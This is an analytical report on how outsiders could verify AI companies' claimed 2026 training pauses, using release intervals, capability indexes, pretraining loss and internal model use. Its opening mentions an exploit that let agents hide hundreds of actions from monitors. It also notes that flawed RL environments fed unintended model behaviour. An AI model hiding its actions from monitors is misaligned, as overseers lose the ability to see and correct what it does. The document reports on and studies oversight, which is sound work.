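METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that evaluate AI safety, examined part of the monitoring and found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this when Reuters reported on the restart. In November, OpenAI named four organisations, including METR, for a pilot in which evaluators work inside the company, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

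### Anthropic's case against a pause

On 14 August, four days before OpenAI announced its two-week pause, Anthropic published a 186-page risk report. Anthropic argued that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in the report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* called this something of a role reversal, since Anthropic had traditionally been the more cautious of the two in public.

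Anthropic's conclusion depends on the safeguards working and on the company knowing what its models can do. The report gave reasons to doubt the second. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic had disclosed building a model, called Model 2, that was more capable than its Claude Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments because its most concrete tests no longer captured increases in ability. If two models both get nearly full marks on a test, the test can't show how far one is ahead of the other.

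Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, but this did not rule out using it for research inside the company. In the report, Anthropic treated automated AI research as a separate category of risk, though its argument about that risk was less formal than its argument about misaligned models.

The August argument is different from the one Anthropic gave in February, when it loosened its earlier promise to pause. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* summarises the February reasoning as a worry that the world becomes less safe if one developer stops while its rivals continue. Evidence about Anthropic's safeguards could undermine the August argument, but the February argument would hold even if those safeguards failed, because it depends on what other companies do. An outsider trying to predict whether Anthropic will stop at a threshold needs to know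 which argument the company would rely on.

Anthropic had stopped some of its own training for several weeks, as Nolan reported. If this pause began soon after the July incidents, it was either still under way or barely over when Anthropic published its argument that a pause was unnecessary. The pause and the argument are compatible, since a company may stop a few runs as a precaution without thinking that safety requires it to stop its most capable models. But a reader who saw only the August headlines would have thought that OpenAI had stopped and Anthropic was working at full speed, when each company had halted part of its training and continued the rest. The public learned of Anthropic's partial pause about a month after the incidents, a longer delay than for the start of OpenAI's September pause.

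Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* described several other changes. The company extended offline monitoring, which checks records after the event, to most of its remaining internal use of frontier agents. It was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. Because the incidents had happened on other organisations' systems, Anthropic asked everyone who tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. Outsiders could check this request more easily than the internal changes, because each testing organisation knows whether it received one.

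The report's length and candour also give some reason to trust it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, was at first sceptical of such reports but came to value this one for disclosing alarming facts that Anthropic could have kept to itself. He approved on the condition that the company had not silently left out the worst. A long list of admissions makes such an omission less plausible but can't rule it out, because readers don't know what a complete list would contain.

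### What "pacing" commits a company to

By August the leading companies had settled on the word "pacing". According to Axios, all of them had joined a letter called Pacing the Frontier. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, explained pacing as giving developers enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or under compulsion, and not as a fixed delay. By that definition, pacing could take two days or two years. An outsider can check whether a developer is pacing itself only by knowing which standards it set and when it met them.

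In July more than a thousand employees of frontier developers had asked the industry for an option to slow down, The Rundown AI reported. Such an option would not oblige anyone to slow down, but it could still be useful. If the companies agreed in advance on how to stop together and check on each other, there would be much less reason for the February worry about rivals racing on.

OpenAI promised to work with other developers on voluntary standards and to advocate compatible international ways of deciding when and how development should slow or stop. It can keep both promises without slowing its own work. The US government's review process for new models was also voluntary, and its details were still unpublished as of an August Axios report, so outsiders could not tell what participating companies had agreed to do.

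Amodei later proposed a pause of 60 to 90 days before a new model is used to help build the next one. This is more specific and deals directly with research automation, but it was a proposal for rules and did not by itself bind Anthropic. To enforce it, an inspector would have to know when the model was finished and when staff first used it for research. Otherwise, a company could start counting the days too early, for example from an unfinished version of the model.

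Anthropic's wider call for a slowdown has attracted suspicion because of its timing. Analysts at Fudan University noted that, days before the call, the company had reportedly filed for a stock listing at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion.

### How observers read the pauses

Toner saw OpenAI's August pause as a positive sign and a possible guide for later cases. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought the company was making a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models. He also argued that even more of its researchers would have left without a pause. Keeping researchers is a selfish motive, but it makes the announcement more believable, because those who use the training systems can see whether the runs have stopped, and a fake pause would not have kept them.

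*OpenAI Paces the Frontier*, published in the newsletter mtslive, described the August pause as a break with the company's history. OpenAI had held back releases before, withholding the full version of GPT-2 in 2019 and delaying GPT-4 for seven months of testing, but it had never stopped training for safety reasons. The training pause was also much harder for outsiders to see than a delayed release, because customers notice a missing product but cannot see a training schedule.

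Some commentators doubted that OpenAI's pacing would last. The Rundown AI suggested that the thousand employees might not have had a two-week pause in mind, and that further pacing might depend on the next security breach or on competition. OpenAI's next pause did follow another incident. The Next Web pointed to commercial pressure and the lack of any referee, but it also gave an example of OpenAI's framework having some effect in June, when the company tightened its controls as its models approached the top threshold for biology.

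Some of Anthropic's critics took its August position as a sign that it would advance relative to its competitors. An analyst who goes by ChrisGPT told Axios that a company refusing to pause while the others did would most likely be first to build artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most kinds of work. The prediction depended on the others having slowed substantially and Anthropic not having slowed at all. Both assumptions were in doubt by early September, when the public knew that Anthropic had paused some training and that OpenAI had restarted its largest run.

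Freedman expected the length and strength of the pauses to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment inside the company. OpenAI cannot directly check whether a model is aligned, so "until it is safe" is a flexible end date. Even a developer that means it can, under pressure to ship, sincerely conclude that the evidence is good enough.

### What a false statement would risk

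A company that announced a pause and secretly carried on could face legal trouble. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against businesses that deceive consumers. It must show that a statement was likely to mislead reasonable consumers and that it was material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. Materiality may be hard to prove for a claim about training, because a subscriber who wants help with spreadsheets may not care whether OpenAI stopped an RL run in August. The FTC would have a stronger case if the company had used its caution to market the product.

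The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement of this kind. It can obtain an order against further deception, and breaking that order can cost the company more than $50,000 per violation. Under California's consumer laws, public prosecutors can seek up to $2,500 per violation. The total could be large if a court counted each misled customer as a separate violation.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars AI developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their frontier models or about how they manage those risks. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million also may not misrepresent whether they are following their published safety framework. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from these larger developers. The law exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable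 in the circumstances.

A $1 million fine is small for companies of this size. In the earlier invented example, a reputation for caution was worth $800 million, so even if the fine were certain, it would take away only 0.125% of the gain. The legal risk comes more from what an investigation could uncover, since prosecutors can demand training records and question staff under oath. Investors who relied on the false statement might also sue.

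SB 53 covers false claims about pauses more clearly at some capability thresholds than at others. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes help with biological weapons, cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and a model's escape from its developer's control. A lie about a pause at a cybersecurity threshold could therefore fall under the law. The definition doesn't mention research automation, so a prosecutor would have to connect a false claim about pausing at that threshold to one of the listed dangers.

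OpenAI's two frameworks complicate this further. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to meet legal requirements, and it describes its Preparedness Framework as also covering practices that go beyond them. The August restrictions on Astra came under the Preparedness Framework. A false claim to have followed that framework might not count as misrepresenting compliance with the Frontier Governance Framework, although the ban on false statements about managing catastrophic risk could still apply.

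The FTC's rules on deception and SB 53 don't help outsiders much with vague or outdated statements. A prosecutor would struggle to disprove OpenAI's claim that it had slowed the pace of scaling. OpenAI's 22 days of silence after training resumed in October would be just as hard to prosecute, because the company had promised only to wait until it was confident.

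## Release dates and benchmark scores

The release of a strong new model proves that the work behind it was finished by that date. A late or missing release is much weaker evidence that work stopped, because a company can withhold a finished model and keep using it. Still, releases are public, frequent and easy to date, so outsiders can check whether the 2026 pauses affected them.

### How irregular releases are

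Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, publishes release dates for the models it scores. The table uses these dates for OpenAI's main releases up to July 2026. It leaves out smaller models, updates released under an existing name, and "Pro" versions, which use more computing power with the same model. The last two dates come from OpenAI's launch of Astra and from Rojas (2026), *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*.

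| Model | Released | Days since the previous one | Announced pauses in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | | |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 48 | None |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 113 | None |
| GPT-5.1 | 13 November 2025 | 98 | None |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 28 | None |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 56 | None |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 28 | None |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 49 | None |
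| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July 2026 | 77 | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 56 | Two-week RL pause, hold on the largest RL run, limits on Astra work |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | 75 | Pause of 20 September to 1 October |

The eight intervals up to GPT-5.6 Sol average 62 days, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 31 days. An interval between about 31 and 93 days is therefore ordinary for OpenAI, and both intervals with pauses fall in that range. Astra followed its predecessor six days sooner than average.

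Anthropic's releases were about as irregular as OpenAI's, with a standard deviation of 31 days, and Google's were more so.

| Company | Main releases, with days since the one before | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (24 February 2025), Opus 4 (87), Opus 4.1 (75), Opus 4.5 (111), Opus 4.6 (73), Opus 4.7 (70), Opus 4.8 (42), Fable 5 (12), Opus 5 (45) | 64 days |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Pro (5 February 2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro (54), Gemini 3 Pro (232), Gemini 3.1 Pro (93) | 126 days |

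Anthropic paused some training for several weeks after its July incidents, but this didn't leave a gap in its release dates either. Opus 5 came out on 24 July, and Anthropic's next model, Fable 5.1, followed at most 41 days later, since OpenAI was already comparing Astra with it on 3 September.

Epoch's dates can be wrong. For example, it lists a version of GPT-4 Turbo labelled November 2023 under January 2024. These averages cover so few releases that a two-month error would change them noticeably, though an error of a few days would hardly matter.

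### The shortest delay that would show

Suppose OpenAI's intervals vary at random around their average in a bell curve. An outsider who is willing to raise a false alarm one time in twenty should then become suspicious when an interval exceeds

62 + 1.9 × 31 × √(1 + 1/8) ≈ 125 days

The factor of 1.9 comes from the t-distribution, which statisticians use for small samples, and the square root allows for the error in an average of only eight intervals. A release that would otherwise have arrived after 62 days would need a delay of 63 days to reach the limit. A 63-day delay would still go unnoticed about half the time, because some releases would otherwise have been early. A delay would have to last about 89 days to be caught four times out of five.

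If the 14-day RL pause had delayed Astra by its full length, the expected interval would have been 76 days instead of 62. The actual interval of 56 days fits slightly better with no delay, giving a likelihood ratio of about 0.83. For GPT-6.2 Astra and the 11-day September pause, the ratio is about 1.09. The product is 0.90, so the release record provides almost no evidence about pauses this short. Someone who was initially 20 per cent sure that the pauses had caused these delays would end up about 18 per cent sure.

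It is much more useful for ruling out long delays. If OpenAI had held Astra back for 90 days, an interval of only 56 days would have been very unlikely, so the ratio falls to about 0.01.

A lasting slowdown would also take a long time to detect. If OpenAI had lengthened its average interval between releases by half, to 93 days, an outsider would typically need about six releases, or a year and a half, to tell the difference by the same standard.

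Comparing companies can also be misleading. At Astra's launch, Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) said that OpenAI had fallen off the "breakneck pace" of its rivals. Between GPT-5.5 in April and Astra in September, Anthropic released four main models to OpenAI's two, counting Astra. But OpenAI was keeping to its usual pace while Anthropic had sped up.

### Astra from test to release

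OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, and said so the next day. It then spent 25 days testing the model and strengthening its safeguards. Astra got full marks on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second version of the test from 20 serious flaws that first became public between June and August. Astra scored 39 per cent on that version, against 5.5 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts also had it attack a well-protected browser and operating system, and it broke into both. OpenAI designated the model Critical on 1 September.

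OpenAI released Astra to organisations in the Daybreak Access programme on 3 September, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Notebookcheck reports that the head of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, wrote a day later that the rollout had reached Plus subscribers. Within about a week, other companies could build on the model through OpenAI's programming interface (API).

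OpenAI's two-week training pause covered some of Astra's training, so it may have delayed the release. Separately, OpenAI said that it had delayed parts of the model's development and release while it built protections against misuse and unauthorised actions. The RL runs that it held back for longer were for later versions, so that hold probably didn't delay Astra.

Based on the dates, the pause can account for at most about 14 days of delay. The release safeguards can account for at most 27, the time between 7 August and 3 September, though some of that would have gone on ordinary testing anyway. A full 41-day delay would mean that Astra could otherwise have come out on 24 July, only 15 days after GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI had left at least 28 days between main releases since early 2025. If it had kept to that minimum, Astra would have come out on 6 August at the earliest, so the whole delay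 was probably four weeks or less. Sam Altman wrote at the launch that "it took us some extra time", in a post quoted by NDTV, but outsiders can't calculate how much without the original release date.

Of the two causes, the safeguards probably took more time. OpenAI trained the model to refuse more requests for help with attacks. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5 per cent, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also had to build monitors that could stop a customer's task partway. Such a delay doesn't necessarily slow research, and OpenAI's own staff had been using Astra for weeks before launch.

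The effect of the training pauses should be easier to find in the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra. It was released 75 days after Astra, which is 13 days longer than the average interval. That difference is close to the length of the 11-day September pause, but intervals routinely differ from the average by more than twice as much.

The version numbers are another clue. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* (Keverenge, 2026) mentions two cheaper models released in between, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, so the 6.1 family came out without its largest model. An attentive customer could have noticed the gap but could not have known the reason for it, and OpenAI could have hidden the gap by choosing other names.

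### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Release dates show when a model came out but not how much better it was than earlier models. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) measures improvement by combining scores from 41 benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single number. Because the best models score nearly full marks on some tests, Epoch AI links easy and hard tests through models that have taken both. If several models do well on one test and badly on another, Epoch can estimate how much harder the second is. It can then compare an old model that took only the easy test with a new one that took only the hard test.

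Epoch arbitrarily sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score at 130 and GPT-5's at 150, so only the differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch recalculates the whole index when it adds models and tests, and Globaia, which charts the results, warns that this can shift older scores by a few points.

In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Since then the record score has risen by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 for earlier kinds of model. At that pace, the record rises about half a point in two weeks and just over one point in a month. The uncertainty in a single score is much larger. Epoch's 90 per cent range for GPT-5.5 Pro runs from 159.0 to 164.9, which is about five months of progress.

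Epoch also publishes a range in which it expects the next record to fall, again with 90 per cent probability. Anthropic's Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 on 9 June 2026. If no company had then released anything better, the record would have stayed inside the expected range until 17 September, 100 days later. If the pace of progress had only halved, the record would have taken about seven months to fall outside the range. Even a much larger change, the rough doubling of the pace in 2024, has been hard to date. Epoch at one point put its start in April of that year, five months earlier than in its later analysis.

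In the autumn of 2026, scores rose faster than the trend. Epoch gave Astra a score of 169, almost four points above the trend line for its release date, or about three months ahead. On 9 November, Anthropic released Fable 5.2, which scored 174. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) noted in *The Epoch Brief* that this was higher than the trend before Astra would have predicted. The score was about five months ahead of the trend and at the top of the expected range. Epoch later found that GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Fable 5.2.

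These scores are evidence against a long slowdown across the industry, but they don't rule out short pauses. OpenAI told reporters that Astra came from its largest training run yet, on more than 100,000 chips. Much of that training probably happened before the July break-in. A company whose research is speeding up can also pause for a month and still score above a trend based on slower years.

An outsider who used OpenAI's scores to look for a pause would have picked the wrong months. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 in April and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161.1 in July, so the company's best score did not rise during a period with no known pause. It then rose by about seven points over the summer, when OpenAI stopped some of its training.

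An outsider who counted only releases that set a new company record on the index, including Pro versions, would have found a statistically unusual gap. OpenAI went 133 days without a record between GPT-5.5 Pro and Astra. The eight previous gaps averaged 62 days, and none exceeded 120. By the method used above, any gap longer than about 114 days counts as unusual. But more than two months of this gap came before July, when OpenAI first paused anything, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored less than a point below the record. Whether a gap looks unusual depends on the rule for counting releases, so an outsider should choose the rule before looking at the dates.

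The apparent rate of progress also depends on the measure used. Astra scored 61.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol 60.9 on another combined measure, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, according to the table OpenAI published at Astra's launch. By that index, OpenAI made almost no progress over the summer, but the company's score on ARC-AGI-3, a test of how well a model copes with unfamiliar environments, rose from 17.8 to 99.9 per cent.

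### What else moves a release date

Companies increasingly release a model in stages, so it may not have a single release date. For example, ChatGPT Plus subscribers got Astra in Codex and in ChatGPT Work, an agent for longer jobs, but the best model they could use in the ordinary chat window was still GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to widen access for defenders later. By contrast, GPT-6.2 Astra reached Work, Codex and the API on the same day.

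Anthropic releases some models in two versions. Linford (2026) reports in *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* that the company offered Fable 5.2 on all its paid plans but gave the less restricted version, Mythos 5.2, only to vetted groups. A list of public launches would therefore omit Mythos 5.2.

Staged access can make a company's progress look faster or slower than it is. A company that has fallen behind can give an early version to a few partners and call it a launch, while one working at full speed can appear cautious by keeping its best model for selected customers. It helps to record both when the first outside customer gets each model and when anyone can buy it. A growing gap between these dates suggests that release safeguards, or a shortage of chips, are holding the model back, but it provides little evidence about whether training has slowed.

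A developer can keep releasing better small models while its next large one is late. Google's last Pro model in Epoch's list came out on 19 February 2026. By 13 August, 175 days later, the list still had no successor, though Google is not known to have paused anything. Google had released three models in its cheaper Flash line since May, and the latest, Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored 157.1 on the ECI, against 154.6 for the Pro model. An outsider who followed only the Pro line would have seen a standstill of almost six months. Counting every launch would have shown that Google was still active, but not whether the new Flash models were better than their predecessors.

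The ECI can also miss real progress when a new model is cheaper, because the index doesn't account for cost. According to OpenAI figures reported by Rojas, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional tasks, at less than a third of the cost. A fall in cost like that could speed up work considerably at a company that uses its own models for research, since the same chips could run about three times as many agents.

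Governments can also interrupt a release. *DiffusionGemma breaks 1,000 tokens/second* reported that in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell in real time which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. To customers, this looked like a company pulling a dangerous model, although Anthropic thought the order was unjustified.

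Failed or disappointing training can also look like caution. In November 2024 several news outlets reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were getting smaller gains than expected from their newest large models. OpenAI released its model as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and it scored 137.6 on the ECI, five points below the o1 reasoning model released ten weeks earlier. If OpenAI had cancelled GPT-4.5 and cited safety, outsiders could not have disproved that explanation from the release record alone.

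GPT-4 came out in March 2023 after about seven months of testing, a delay far longer than the 89 days that outsiders could usually detect at OpenAI's recent pace. But in 2022 OpenAI had no regular series of releases to compare it with. It also launched ChatGPT with an older model that November, while GPT-4 was still in testing, which made the company look busy to the public.

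## Progress inside the company: training loss and internal use of models

A company that keeps its best models for its own staff can look cautious to customers while its research speeds up. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, warned in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that internal use of AI could speed up a company's research without outsiders noticing. Outsiders need internal figures to distinguish such a company from one that has slowed down. In the second half of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both published figures on how well their pretrained models predict text, and OpenAI also reported how much its researchers use AI agents.

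### How well a model predicts text

Log-perplexity measures how badly a pretrained model predicts the next token of a text that it did not see in training, so a lower figure is better. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester shows the model "I really like" and looks up the probability it gave to "chocolate". The tester does the same for the other tokens, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages the results:

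log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

Suppose a model gives "really" a probability of 0.2, "like" 0.5 and "chocolate" 0.1. The negative logarithms are 1.61, 0.69 and 2.30, and their average, the log-perplexity, is 1.54. If a later model gives "chocolate" a probability of 0.2 and the other words the same probabilities as before, its log-perplexity is 1.30. Engineers also call this average the pretraining loss, because pretraining adjusts the model to reduce it.

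The tester measures the model's log-perplexity before any RL, so the figure won't change if a company improves only its RL. Letting a finished model reason at length before it answers doesn't lower the figure either.

### OpenAI's figures since GPT-3.5

AI companies rarely publish their loss figures. Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November 2026. He acknowledged that this would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but thought the industry's need for shared safety measures outweighed that concern. The table gives the main figures, from the summary in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column converts each figure into the average probability (strictly, the geometric mean) that the model assigns to the correct next token.

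| Model | Log-perplexity | Average probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| A model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | about 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% |

Two days later, in an analysis for METR titled *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined OpenAI's data on 13 models. They plotted log-perplexity against release date and fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, leaving an unreleased internal model out of the fit. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the later one.

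Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, pointed out that the figure hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. He concluded that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training and the switch to reasoning models. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3, released in February 2026.

Outsiders who followed only benchmark scores would not have noticed such a sharp change. METR returned to this puzzle on 5 December, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). It noted that OpenAI's perplexity data break with their earlier trend, while two indexes of ability, the ECI and the MCI, do not. It suggested that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. For example, a model with much better pretraining might gain less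 from extra reasoning, so its test scores would rise no faster than before. METR presented this as a hypothesis, in a note that had gone through less review than its usual reports.

### Why the fall became steeper

Loss might well have fallen faster if AI agents had sped up OpenAI's research, but there are more ordinary explanations. In *gw's Shortform*, a page of comments on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model known as Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. By then OpenAI also had more computing power than its earlier pretraining had used. On this account, the company applied two years of ordinary improvements in a few months and then began larger runs. gw called this the null hypothesis to beat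 and criticised METR for leaving it out of its report.

If gw is right, the fall should level off once OpenAI has used up its old ideas and spare chips, because it can catch up on two years of delayed work only once. If agents are making research faster, and better models make better agents, the fall should continue or steepen. There is less than a year of data after the breakpoint, which isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

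The philosopher Toby Ord raised the possibility that part of the change could also be an artefact of the measurement, which Mowshowitz thought unlikely but could not rule out. Ord also pointed out that OpenAI measured perplexity on code, and that companies now emphasise code more when training their models. A newer model might therefore improve faster on this test than on ordinary prose.

Another complication is that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens when it moved from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for this. Suppose a passage takes 250 tokens under the old method and a model's log-perplexity is 0.90, for a total of 225. If the new method divides the passage into 240 longer tokens and the model predicts the passage equally well, the total stays the same but the average rises to 0.94. That increase would cancel out more than a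 year and a half of progress at the earlier rate. Such a change could have made the years before 2026 look flatter than they were, but it can't explain the drop since then unless OpenAI changed its tokens again.

More data from OpenAI would help to separate these explanations. Raschka wanted the same chart with training computation in place of dates. On that chart, the points would continue along the old curve if loss fell in 2026 only because OpenAI used more computation, and would drop below it if the company had found better methods. Figures for ordinary prose would help test Ord's concern about code, and the end date of each pretraining run would let readers correct for long delays before release.

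Better methods seem to matter a great deal at Anthropic. Its chief architect, Sam McCandlish, wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations each to train, and often far fewer, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). These included models that advanced the frontier. An outsider who expected progress to require ever larger training runs could have mistaken runs of this size for a slowdown.

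### What the pauses could have changed

OpenAI's pauses between July and October 2026 don't conflict with a steeper fall in loss. The company mainly stopped RL and the use of tools, neither of which affects log-perplexity. Even if the September pause covered pretraining, which is unclear, it lasted only 11 days. At the new rate, that is worth

0.156 × 11 ÷ 365 ≈ 0.005

OpenAI quotes these figures to two decimal places, so a change of 0.005 could be lost in rounding. A two-month halt would make a difference of about 0.026, roughly a third of the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which an outsider with regular measurements might detect.

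A lasting return to the pace of 2022 to 2025 would be easier to detect, because after six months log-perplexity would be about 0.067 higher than on the new trend. But OpenAI has not committed to publishing these figures regularly, so it could stop just when they became most informative.

METR's plot uses release dates on its horizontal axis, so a model that OpenAI finished in May and released in September counts as September's progress. If safety work delays the next release, the improvement seems to come later, even though pretraining never slowed. If OpenAI withheld that model altogether, it would not appear on the plot.

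The loss data therefore neither confirm nor refute OpenAI's claim in August that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling", because they don't show how fast the company could have scaled.

### Who sets the test

OpenAI took its test text from its own codebase and kept it out of training. It had already used internal code as its main test when developing GPT-4.5, according to Weights & Biases, a company that makes software for tracking training runs. Because the code is private, a model can't have memorised it from the internet, which is an advantage over public benchmarks, but nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the measurement. OpenAI acknowledges that it held out only a small amount of text, which makes differences between individual models less certain.

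The company also chooses which models to show. A chart of 13 models could omit failed pretraining runs or models that OpenAI keeps for research. OpenAI could appear slow by leaving out its best recent model, even if every figure it published were true. In November, though, it included an unreleased internal model, which is evidence of its candour on that occasion.

OpenAI has mixed incentives to report fast progress. Such a report might impress investors, but it would undermine a claim to have slowed, so the company is unlikely to invent one to persuade regulators of its caution. The disclosure is more believable because it helps rivals, who now know roughly how far OpenAI's pretraining has come.

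An outside body could solve much of the problem by keeping a test text secret and testing each company's models on it. The companies would have to give it access to their pretrained models, including unreleased ones, and the body would have to correct for differences in how the models divide text into tokens. It would still need to know that it had seen every model.

### A shared limit on loss

Pachocki published the figures partly to propose "common limits" for the industry. Each company would promise not to go below a certain loss until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet an agreed milestone. This would turn a vague claim of slowing down into one that a measurement could refute. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (September 2026) wrote that better pretraining was making models much smarter even when they did not write out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor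 to read.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, welcomed the idea on 4 December and published Anthropic's loss curve. But he saw three drawbacks to a limit based on loss. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) reported these drawbacks with figures.

The first problem with using training loss to measure progress is that it doesn't reflect the capability added by reinforcement learning (RL). GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but on Anthropic's internal scale of ability GPT-4o scores 127 and o1 scores 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3, but it scores 137 and o3 scores 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

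Kaplan's second objection is that a company could easily change its training to make its loss look worse without weakening the model. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, gives an extreme example. A model that never produces the letter Z gives a probability of zero to every token containing one, so its log-perplexity is infinite on any text containing a Z, though the model may be very capable otherwise. A real company would need a subtler method, but an outsider who saw only the loss figures could wrongly conclude that the company had slowed development.

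Kaplan also worried that a limit on pretraining would push companies to put more effort into RL, where he sees a greater risk that models will learn unintended behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of RL training environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some of the recent incidents.

Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under such a limit. He used 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, all of them open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their files. For each, he measured the log-perplexity of the underlying pretrained model and looked up the ECI score of the finished model. He then fitted a formula that predicts the score from log-perplexity and release date. With log-perplexity held fixed, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95 per cent interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same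 period, so post-training and other advances outside pretraining accounted for about 52 per cent of that improvement (95 per cent interval 35 to 75).

Ivanov concluded that a limit on loss could at most roughly halve the speed of AI progress. He was unsure whether the result applied to companies like OpenAI, particularly if a limit led them to shift effort to RL. If it does apply, a company that froze its pretraining for six months would still gain about three and a half points on the ECI. An outsider looking for a complete halt would see scores keep rising and might wrongly accuse the company of cheating.

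Ivanov calculated perplexity on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection, all published after the models' training data ended, and the choice of text made little difference to the result. This makes the emphasis on code, which concerned Ord, a less likely explanation for OpenAI's curve, although OpenAI's models may differ from the open-weight ones Ivanov tested.

### Models that only the staff can use

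Even a complete loss curve doesn't show what a company does with its models after training. Outsiders can sometimes work out how long staff had access to a model before its public release.

The clearest delay in 2025 was for o3, which OpenAI demonstrated by showing test results in December 2024, almost four months before customers could use the model. The evidence for 2026 comes partly from OpenAI's spending data. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, noticed that the median OpenAI researcher's spending on agents stayed at about $150 to $165 a day into July, then rose to about $600 by late August. He guessed that staff had gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, they had it for five or six weeks before its release on 3 September.

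OpenAI may have had GPT-6.2 Astra for longer before releasing it. gw guessed that this model, or another built on the same pretraining, solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI published that solution on 8 September and released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. If gw is right, the pretrained model existed for at least 70 days before the public could use anything built on it.

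Kaplan's charts included three internal models, from August, September and November 2026, that Anthropic had not released by 4 December, when the August model was at least three months old. 机器之心 reported that the November model was well ahead of Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model, in both loss and general ability.

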